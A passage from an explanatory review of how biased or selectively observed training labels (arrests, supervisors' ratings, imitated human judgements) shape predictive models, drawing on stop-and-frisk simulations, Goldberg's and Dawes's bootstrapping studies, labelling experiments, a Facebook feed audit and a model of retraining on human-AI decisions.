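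The results so far assume that the model uses race. If race is left out but other features reveal it completely, the results still hold. If they reveal it only partly, Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can widen or narrow. Suppose nearly all whites but very few African Americans have some feature, and the extra African Americans whom prejudiced officers search are among those few. The results of those searches then mostly affect the predictions for whites.

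In the panel example, the reversal is weaker but still present when the model is given the postcode but not the group. Trained on the true outcomes of accepted people, this model predicts 0.79 for the postcode where most of the applicants from B live and 0.76 for everywhere else. A model trained to imitate the panel's decisions gives that postcode a lower score than the rest. A proxy feature can therefore raise or lower an applicant's score, depending on the label used in training.

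### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a program under which New York police stopped over 4 million pedestrians and made more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops of whites and African Americans that led to a search, since searches had results. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", served as *U*.

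In one part of the data, the researchers estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband from all the available information, including the stated reason. In the other part, they treated only people whose estimated chance exceeded a threshold as searched, with a different threshold for each race. Half of the people always counted as searched, but African Americans' share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. The researchers then trained the three kinds of model without the stated reason and counted how many African Americans each model placed in the top half of predicted risk.

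As the simulated prejudice grew, that number fell for the model trained on search results but rose for the model trained on the decision to search and for the one that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing. The pattern the theorems predict therefore also appears with ordinary logistic regression and limited data. The simulation can't show that a model trained on the actual New York searches would favour African Americans, because the researchers imposed the prejudice themselves, on people whom officers had already chosen to search.

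### What bias reversal assumes

The result requires three conditions: selective labels, taste-based discrimination, and useful information that the decision-makers had and the data lack. If the decision-makers had no such information, accepted and rejected people with the same record would do equally well, and the model would learn the true rate for both groups.

Rambachan and Roth extend the theorems to officers who make random errors, under certain conditions on the noise, but warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping or noisier judgements of one group, may behave differently. Suppose the panel's judgements of applicants from B were so noisy that it learned nothing about them beyond what was in the file. It would in effect be choosing among them at random, and 70% of those it accepted would do well, compared with 75% for A. A model trained on these outcomes would rank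 A higher even though the groups are equally good.

The theorems also describe an ideal model with unlimited data, whose builder does not correct for selection or fairness. But their most important assumption is that *Y* itself is measured without bias. In policing, that assumption would fail if officers fabricated evidence against African Americans or ignored evidence against whites.

### The panel example with each label

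The panel example shows how much depends on that assumption. The table lists the predictions an ideal model would make for an applicant from each group.

| Label | People in the training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the panel | All applicants | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Did well | Accepted only | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Did well, with rejected people counted as failures | All applicants | 0.45 | 0.36 |
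| Rated a success by supervisors | Accepted only | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Rated a success, with rejected people counted as failures | All applicants | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Truth: would do well if accepted | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model trained on the true outcomes of accepted applicants predicts 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B. Both figures are too high because the panel had some ability to pick good applicants, and B's is higher because the panel was harder on B. If the organisation ranked applicants by these predictions and filled its 105 places from the top, it would take everyone from B and only five people from A. This would be unfair to A, even though the outcomes are perfectly accurate.

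When the system learns from supervisors' ratings, the predicted success rates are 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, and the same ranking procedure now takes everyone from A and five people from B. The supervisors missed a quarter of the successes in B, but missing anything more than one in sixteen would have been enough to push B's predicted rate below A's and cancel the bias reversal. An organisation that relies on bias reversal to protect a group therefore needs to measure outcomes very accurately.

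Using the ratings and counting rejected people as failures gives 0.45 and 0.27, a wider gap than the panel's own. Training on outcome labels can therefore be worse than imitating the panel. To get close to 0.70 for both groups, the organisation would have to accept some applicants at random and find a better measure than the ratings.

### Why the recorded data cannot reveal label bias

The supervisors' ratings suffer from label bias, a gap between the performance measure and the target construct that differs between groups. The organisation might hope to find it by analysing its files. They contain 27 rated successes among the 45 people accepted from B, or 60%, which is the product of two unknown numbers:

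share rated a success = share who did well × share of successes recognised

In the example this is 0.80 × 0.75, but 0.60 × 1.00 gives the same answer. In that case only 60% of the people accepted from B did well, and the supervisors missed none of them. Because both possibilities produce identical files, a million more ratings by the same supervisors would make the estimate of the 60% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

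*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument that the probability of seeing a given set of records depends only on how the measured outcome is distributed. Any two accounts of the true outcome that imply the same distribution of measured outcomes therefore fit the records equally well, and any reason to prefer one must come from outside the records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* likewise calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data".

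It can help to gather extra evidence through an experiment, such as asking supervisors to rate the same piece of work under names that suggest different groups, or through a second measure of the same thing. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares several possible labels for the same patients. It found a significant difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was cost, but none when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

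A disagreement between two measures suggests that at least one is biased, but not which one. Agreement between them may be weak evidence that they are unbiased, since both could have the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that use arrests to stand for crimes, and that this could give "a false sense of security".

### Arrests as a measure of crime

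Arrest records leave out crimes that never lead to an arrest and include people who committed no crime. If these errors fell equally on everyone, arrests would understate crime but could still rank people by risk. To find out whether the errors do fall equally, researchers need a measure of offending that doesn't come from the police.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite two studies that found differences in enforcement that differences in behaviour did not explain. Katherine Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. They found that police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. William Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones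 and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after they accounted for the amount of speeding.

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, an unedited conference draft by a law professor at Oxford, summarises the wider literature. It cites a meta-analysis that found police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Some criminologists estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested, while others find gaps of between 9% and 22%. The direction of the bias seems well supported, but someone building a system who wanted to correct for it would need to know its size for the relevant offences and place, which these figures don't provide.

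A model trained on arrests can predict arrests accurately for everyone and still exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a system which uses arrests as a proxy for crime can only make racist policing worse. This seems too strong, because the alternative is usually a judge who also sees arrest records and may be prejudiced. Researchers have to test whether a tool does better or worse than that judge.

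### When more features make predictions worse

Builders usually give a model all the information they have, on the theory that training will give little weight to whatever doesn't help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail when the label is biased. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Provided the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again, since the police are still there. A model trained on arrests will therefore predict a higher risk for people in that neighbourhood, even though living there indicates a slightly lower risk of offending among people with the same record.

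They make this precise with equations in which arrests depend on neighbourhood and behaviour, and future behaviour resembles past behaviour. They set the strength of each of these links to 0.4. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everybody gives a mean squared error of 1. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations imply the following errors.

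| Features used by a model trained on arrests | Error in predicting future arrests | Error in predicting future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the model look better when its builder tests it on arrests, but it turns a slightly useful forecast of crime into one that is worse than ignoring the individual altogether.

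Leaving a feature out of a model makes predictions of the truth more accurate if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, the feature's correlations with the label and with the truth have opposite signs. This theorem requires the model's predictions to change linearly with the feature. If the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, the usual advice to add features is right. A builder can calculate the correlation with the label, but nobody has the data to calculate the correlation with the truth. The decision to include a feature therefore often rests on what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call "unverifiable assumptions".

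Their first case study makes the same point with real arrests. It covers 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of past arrests to predict rearrest, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district was better at identifying simulated reoffenders when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere. The model with the district was better when they were sufficiently more likely to. The study doesn't establish which is true of that county, so it can't say whether a court there should use the district. It does show that testing the models on rearrests wouldn't answer the question. (A second study, on healthcare costs,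 found that a model with fewer features identified more of the sickest patients.)

Rambachan and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. In their theory, a public-spirited decision-maker trains the most accurate possible model of the measured outcome, using every feature, including group membership, and then corrects the predictions. If she believes that supervisors miss a quarter of B's successes, she divides B's prediction of 0.60 by 0.75 and gets 0.80. She would discard the ratings only if she thought they were unrelated to real performance.

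The two positions are compatible because they assume different amounts of knowledge. Including the neighbourhood would help someone who knew all the links between policing, neighbourhood and crime, and so could convert a forecast of arrests into a sound forecast of crime, but anyone who will use the arrest forecast as it stands is better off leaving the neighbourhood out. The correction also works only if the belief it is based on is right. If the supervisors had rated everybody correctly, dividing by 0.75 would turn a correct 0.60 into a mistaken 0.80.

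### What an unbiased measure would have to be

A measure's errors have to average zero within each group, not just over the whole workforce, because overrating group A can cancel out underrating group B. Even then, a model that uses other features, such as postcode, could go wrong. If supervisors underrate people from B who live in one postcode and overrate the rest of B, the errors can average zero across the group while the model learns to mark down people from that postcode.

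It is safe for the error to be unrelated to the truth and to every feature available to the model, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features help under this condition. The error doesn't have to average zero, since the ranking would be the same if every rating were five points too low. The order would also stay the same if supervisors missed a quarter of the successes in both groups, although the predictions would fall from 0.75 and 0.80 to 0.56 and 0.60.

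Checking any of these conditions directly requires knowing the truth. Jacobs and Wallach recommend the indirect checks that social scientists use for things nobody can observe, such as intelligence or social class. They begin with reliability, which means that similar inputs should give similar results. Their example is a type of model that scores teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Reliability can't rule out bias, though, because a bias can be consistent.

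The other checks are for construct validity, or whether the measurements mean what people think they mean. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which would raise questions like these about the supervisors' ratings.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the ratings |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible to people who know the work? |
| Content | Do they cover everything that counts as doing well, and nothing else? |
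| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures that have already proved sound? |
| Discriminant | Do they vary with something they shouldn't, such as an employee's accent? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that supervisors didn't use, such as complaints from customers? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support well-founded beliefs about the work, such as that training improves it? |
| Consequential | What happens to employees and the workplace when the organisation acts on them? |

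Predictive validity is the extent to which ratings are related to anything else that good work should affect. It is easy to confuse with what builders usually test, which is how well the model predicts ratings left out of its training data.

The teacher scores also did badly on several of these checks. Sarah Wysocki received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. One widely used scoring system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white or poorer pupils. Jacobs and Wallach accept that more effective teachers might have avoided those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities. They may well be right, but the scores alone can't show whether they are, for the same reason that the organisation's files can't show whether its supervisors are fair.

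On this account, validity is a matter of degree. An organisation can collect evidence that its measure treats groups alike, and some measures will have much more evidence than others, but no single test can prove that a measure is unbiased.

### Choosing a measure as a value judgement

Some critics argue that no measure can be neutral. Even if the supervisors rated everyone perfectly, somebody still decided that success meant performance in the first year rather than, say, staying for five years or helping colleagues, and each definition would favour different applicants. The COMPAS documentation describes its approach as "an objective method". Jacobs and Wallach reply that measurement always involves assumptions and is never objective, and that calling a score objective hides the values built into it. They want disputes about values argued openly, because the people affected find it harder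 to take part when the dispute looks like mathematics.

Cofone applies the objection to the common claim that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Accuracy is always agreement with some chosen label. In the example, raising B's predictions from 0.60 to 0.80 makes the model less accurate about the ratings but more accurate about how the people the panel accepted performed. Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. This is convincing where the label is biased against the group that the adjustment helps, but an adjustment can still make predictions worse where the label is sound. Cofone accepts that the trade-off can occur in particular situations.

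What an organisation should aim for is a question of values that data can't answer. Whether a measure tracks that aim equally well for different groups is largely a factual question, but values affect it too. People who disagree about what merit is will also disagree about whether a test captures it, and consequential validity explicitly brings values into the assessment of a measure.

The usual reply to the objection is that people who make decisions by judgement also make value judgements, and that an explicit measure can at least be inspected. The panel in the example never wrote down its penalty, and training a model to imitate the panel doesn't make the penalty explicit. COMPAS had a written definition of reoffending, so its critics knew that it counted arrests.

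Rambachan and colleagues turn this reply into a formal argument about regulation. A regulator who oversees human managers doesn't know which firms discriminate or which characteristics predict productivity. A prejudiced firm can therefore screen applicants on a characteristic that mostly identifies their group and claim that it matters for the job. If firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics are predictive and hold every firm to the same standard. In the theory, firms then discriminate less than when people make all the decisions.

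This depends on full disclosure. If the algorithm is secret, the regulator must fall back on roughly the rules that apply to human managers. The theory also assumes that the groups are equally productive after accounting for recorded characteristics, which a real regulator might have to establish.

Disclosure has to cover the label as well as the code. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, calls for dataset documentation to state who chose the labels and how they produced them. The documentation should also flag labels at high risk of bias, such as those that depend on an individual's discretion or stand in for something else. Supervisors' ratings would fit both descriptions. An applicant from B could learn from such a warning what to challenge, but finding the nine people the supervisors overlooked would require a separate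 check of the supervisors' work.

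## Laboratory studies of human judges and models trained on them

An organisation with no trustworthy record of outcomes may have little choice but to train a model to imitate its staff. Psychologists have tested such models since the 1960s and have usually found them slightly more accurate than the people they imitate.

### Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom staff at seven American hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then built a linear model of each psychologist by finding the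 weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

The measure of accuracy was the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which would be 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
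| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Formula based on the actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

The gain from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist whose judgments they were trained on, and none was much less accurate. The result also held for patients the models had not learned from. When Goldberg fitted each model to half of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the other half, the model was more accurate 86% of the time. When he fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients, the figure was 72%.

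Goldberg proposed the method only for situations where outcomes are unavailable. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally learns what happened. Where outcomes are available, he thought a formula fitted to them should replace the expert's judgement. The last row of the table supports this, since the formula predicted outcomes much better than the typical psychologist or the typical model.

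A model of the averaged ratings was no more accurate than the ratings themselves. Averaging 29 psychologists' ratings had already removed most of the noise, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost some of their skill because a linear formula can't express all of it. Goldberg suspected that pooling judges generally improves accuracy more than modelling them does. But pooling requires every judge to look at every case, whereas a model frees them for other work.

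The diagnoses were themselves decisions by clinicians, so this is not a test against an independent fact. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably meaning that the clinicians who made the diagnoses had not relied on the same questionnaire. In those three groups, the typical psychologist's judgments had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.20 with the diagnoses. The typical model did better in two groups and worse in the third.

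### When a model beats its judge

Goldberg explained the results with the lens-model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

accuracy of judge = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

All four quantities are correlations. *R*ₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis from the scores. *R*ₛ measures how well the judge's own linear model predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it shows how close the judge's weights are to the best ones. *C* is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the linear model in the same cases, and in the same direction, as the diagnosis departs from the best formula.

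The linear model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears:

accuracy of model = *G* × *R*ₑ

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the condition under which the model wins:

*G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The left side is what the judge loses by applying their own formula inconsistently, and the right side is what they gain from any real insight the formula leaves out. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The left side is therefore about 0.07 and the right side about 0.05, and the difference is roughly the model's advantage.

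Psychologists at the time believed that reading an MMPI profile depended on complex patterns among the scores. If that had been true, and if these psychologists had been good at reading the patterns, *C* would have been large and they would have been more accurate than the models. The low value of *C* suggests that most of what they did beyond simple addition was noise.

### Dawes's admissions study and random weights

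Dawes's 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a similar study of admissions to the University of Oregon's psychology department. Faculty members rated 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of 0.19 with these ratings, and a model trained to imitate the committee reached 0.25. A model trained on the faculty ratings themselves, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, reached 0.38 when tested on students it had not learned from.

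The committee's figure is weak evidence. It is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The comparison also has a selective labels problem. It includes only students the committee rated highly enough to admit, which narrows the range of the ratings and so lowers the correlation. Selection would have narrowed the range of grades and test scores too, but probably by less.

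Dawes at first explained the success of such models much as Goldberg did, saying that experts follow good principles inconsistently and a model extracts the principles. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he tested this explanation and concluded "I was wrong." If the experts' weights contained special knowledge, models that used them should have done better than models with arbitrary weights. A research assistant put all the features on a common scale, arranged them so that higher values pointed towards the predicted result, and generated 10,000 sets of random positive weights for each task. The 1979 review gives these correlations for four of the tasks.

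| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotic or neurotic (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

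On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, and equal weights beat the judges' weights every time. The judges contributed their knowledge of which features mattered and in which direction. Formulas that use the same features in the same directions produce similar rankings even when their weights are quite different. For instance, if two features are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.80 with a formula that counts the second one double.

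Equal weights even beat the outcome-trained model in three of the four tasks. Dawes attributes this to small samples, because a model needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per feature before its fitted weights become better than equal ones, and the grade predictions had 90 students for 10 features. Training on outcomes was clearly best in Goldberg's data, which had 861 patients for 11 scores. An organisation with few recorded outcomes can therefore ask its staff which features matter and weight those equally, instead of training a model on past decisions. Staff can still introduce bias by choosing a feature that favours one group, but others can inspect that choice.

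Dawes says that people differ from formulas in being good at picking and coding information but bad at combining it. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression trained on survival could predict it from the features the doctors had recorded. A model trained to imitate the severity ratings would presumably have been almost useless for predicting survival.

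### Later evidence on accuracy

One early study seemed to contradict the pattern. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out, from financial ratios, which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for the models of them. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which linear models handle badly, and rescaled them. After that, 72% of the models beat their loan officers. (Dawes points out that simply ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities got 80% right.)

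Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. In this literature, "bootstrapping" usually means replacing a judge with a model of the judge. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks. On average, their correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). In the studies that allowed correction for measurement error, the corrected estimate was 0.23.

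The average gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, and only 0.03 for experts, with an interval that included zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann don't regard this as clear evidence that expertise makes a difference. Still, an organisation that wants to copy experienced staff should probably expect a gain closer to 0.03. It could also lose accuracy, as in one study where clinicians who estimated people's IQ from an inkblot test beat their models by 0.17. The meta-analysis left out studies in which judges received feedback on their accuracy, so it provides little evidence about jobs where people quickly learn from their mistakes.

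### Bias against groups, which the accuracy studies left out

These comparisons measured accuracy over everyone in the sample, not whether the judges marked down one sex or race or whether the models learned to do the same. Goldberg quoted a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share "common misconceptions" about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions. Similarly, Dawes wrote in 1971 that a model extracts good principles only if the judge's departures from them are "not systematically related to the variables the decision maker is considering". Errors caused by tiredness or headaches meet that condition, but a penalty on one group does not if those variables include the group or a proxy for it.

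A model can pass Goldberg's test and still have a strong bias. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two equally strong groups, A and B, and a perfect reading of their records would have a correlation of 0.71 with how well they actually do. A judge reads the records correctly, except for taking one point off everyone in group B and adding noise with a standard deviation of one point, which is also the standard deviation of the records themselves.

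| | Correlation with the truth | Gap between groups, in standard deviations of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Model of the judge, with group included | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Model without the penalty | 0.71 | 0 |

As in the panel example, removing the noise widens the gap between the groups, even though the model is much more accurate than the judge. In the lens-model equation, the penalty lowers *G* from 1 to 0.89, but *G* also falls if a judge gives test scores or grades the wrong weight, so a low value is not enough to identify discrimination. Calculating *G* requires data on outcomes, which an organisation in this position lacks.

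The laboratory evidence therefore supports imitation as a way to make judgements more consistent and usually slightly more accurate. Whether those judgements are fair depends on the labels, and three more recent experiments examined how people produce them.

### Labels that describe and labels that judge

Goldberg's psychologists were trying to match a diagnosis that somebody else had made, but for some decisions human judgement is itself the standard. For example, whether an outfit breaks a school's dress code depends on how people understand and apply the code. Someone building an automated system might still prefer to have people record only plain facts ("the skirt is short") and let software apply the rule. This looks more objective and seems likely to give the same answers.

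Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that it doesn't. They invented four rules, covering clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each rule banned three features. The rule on dogs, for instance, banned any that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. They chose 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited a total of 3,373 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

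One group of participants never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

The people who only described the items produced more verdicts of violation under all four rules. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed by more than chance would explain for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Disagreement was more common in borderline cases, reaching 63% of the borderline meals.

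Mistakes on individual features could explain part of this, because one wrong tick is enough to report a violation. Someone who wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time will report a violation for about 14% of items that have none of them. But that can't be the whole explanation, since people who were judging violations also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Knowing what the labels were for doesn't fully explain the difference either. The researchers told a third group the setting (that the clothes were for an office or school, for example) but not the rule, and this group's labels still differed from the judgements. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer would count against somebody.

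They then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct judgements as the right answers. Under all four rules, the models trained on descriptions were less accurate and more likely to find violations that people had not. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to judgement labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

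The result depends on treating the direct judgements as correct, because a model is best at predicting the kind of label it learned from, as with the image models in *HumanDec*. Treating them as correct is reasonable when the aim is to apply a rule as people would apply it, and in that case imitating people has an advantage over a method that seems more factual. It would be wrong for a question such as whether a patient has pneumonia, where people's leniency doesn't change the answer.

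The participants were also online workers applying invented rules to strangers' clothes and dogs, and nobody faced a real penalty. The researchers deliberately chose items in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present, so the differences would probably be smaller for ordinary items. The experiment hardly addresses bias between groups. A preliminary check found that the gap in predicted violations between the two kinds of model was almost the same for comments mentioning men (13.5%) and comments mentioning women (14.6%).

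Balagopalan and colleagues want builders to collect new judgements under conditions that limit bias, rather than train on whatever decisions an institution already has. They accept that this costs much more.

### Quick choices and deliberate choices

One such condition is how much time people have to decide. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from psychological research showing that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. If so, an algorithm trained on hurried decisions should inherit more bias than one trained on careful decisions by the same kind of people.

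In their first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films to watch from a list. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences between the films could not explain any effect of the names. They also varied the time pressure. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

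Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group, up from 17.8% for other films. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank the films for the same new people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

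Agan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 753 white men. Neither the hurried nor the unhurried participants showed a statistically significant preference for their own group, but the algorithms trained on their choices did. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked that group 3.3 places higher, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked it 1.9 places higher. The researchers' explanation, which matches the theory of imitation, is that the algorithm's predictions contain less noise than individual choices, so a small preference is easier to detect, and ranking then magnifies it.

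The evidence that haste makes the algorithms more biased is weaker. In the first experiment, the significance level reported for the 1.4 points implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 1.7-point difference between the two conditions could be chance. In the second experiment, haste had no apparent effect on the human choices. Each algorithm learned from the choices of only a few hundred people, and it would have learned a chance bias in those choices as readily as a real one. Choosing a film is also very different from choosing an employee.

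Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that an algorithm which automates a radiologist predicts diagnoses made in the moment, while its builders hope for the radiologist's reflective judgement. Radiologists might avoid some errors if they had more time, but the recorded diagnoses don't identify which ones.

### The audit of Facebook

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends and learns from behaviour such as scrolling and liking. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from whom users decide to add. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking more carefully about adding friends than about interacting with posts.

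In the main audit, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom. Research staff recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed and noted the apparent race of the people who posted them. The users, who were not told that the study concerned race, rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher, with a standard error of 0.21. The researchers also checked People You May Know with 436 of the users and detected no difference, and the confidence interval ruled out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places.

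They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed again favoured the user's own group, by 1.11 places. The estimate for People You May Know was about a fifth of a place, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.84 places. The contrast between the two algorithms is therefore much less certain in India.

The American users' ratings showed no clear preference for their own group, which suggests that News Feed learned something from their behaviour that they would not endorse. Users concealing a preference seems unlikely to explain much of this result, because they didn't know the subject of the study and rated posts one at a time.

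The audit provides good evidence that News Feed leans toward users' own group, but only suggestive evidence about the cause. It is hard to attribute the contrast between the two algorithms to haste, because they do different jobs and only Facebook knows exactly what they learn from. The audit also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The friend-suggestion algorithm could therefore appear neutral among equally familiar people while ranking them differently from how users would want.

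Agan and colleagues propose using the careful choices to correct the quick ones if haste is causing the bias. A platform that records both can train a model to predict where they differ and adjust its rankings accordingly, without anyone having to identify the disadvantaged groups in advance. An employer could try something similar by giving reviewers extra time on a random sample of applications. The correction would remove only the bias that haste adds, since reviewers with a considered preference for one group will show it in both sets of decisions.

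### Retraining on decisions that people made with a model's help

In the studies described so far, people made the training decisions on their own. Once an organisation starts using a model, its staff see the model's suggestions, and their decisions become the training data for the next version. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) worked out where this could lead in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*.

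Let *u* be the quality of a model's answers, measured against the truth, and let *D*(*u*) be the quality of people's answers when they have that model's help. If the next model copies those answers perfectly, then

quality of next model = *D*(*u*)

Each version of the model is better than the last if people improve on its suggestions, and worse if they make them worse. The process settles where *D*(*u*) = *u*, the point at which people no longer change the quality of the answers. There may be several such points, some much better than others. An organisation that measures only agreement with its staff can't tell which one it has reached, because the model and the staff agree at all of them.

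To estimate *D*, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with a known best answer. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person picks from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, but people find the problem hard. The researchers recruited 1,408 people in Britain and analysed the results of 1,289. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some had no help, while others saw suggestions from one of six models. Depending on the model, the solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

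| Quality of the model's suggestions | Quality of people's answers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 90.9% |
| 72% (worst model) | 89.4% |
| 92% (best model) | 92.6% |

People given the worst model improved greatly on its suggestions, although they may have done slightly worse than people with no help (the difference was not statistically significant). People given the best model improved on its suggestions by only about half a percentage point, which could be chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that if a company started with any of these models and kept retraining, quality would rise and settle at around 92%.

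Sühr and colleagues did not carry out the retraining. They trained all six models on the best solutions to knapsack problems and inferred the path by joining up the six results. This assumes that each new model would copy people perfectly and that people would respond to it as they did to a model of similar quality in the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on people's answers would probably follow a different path.

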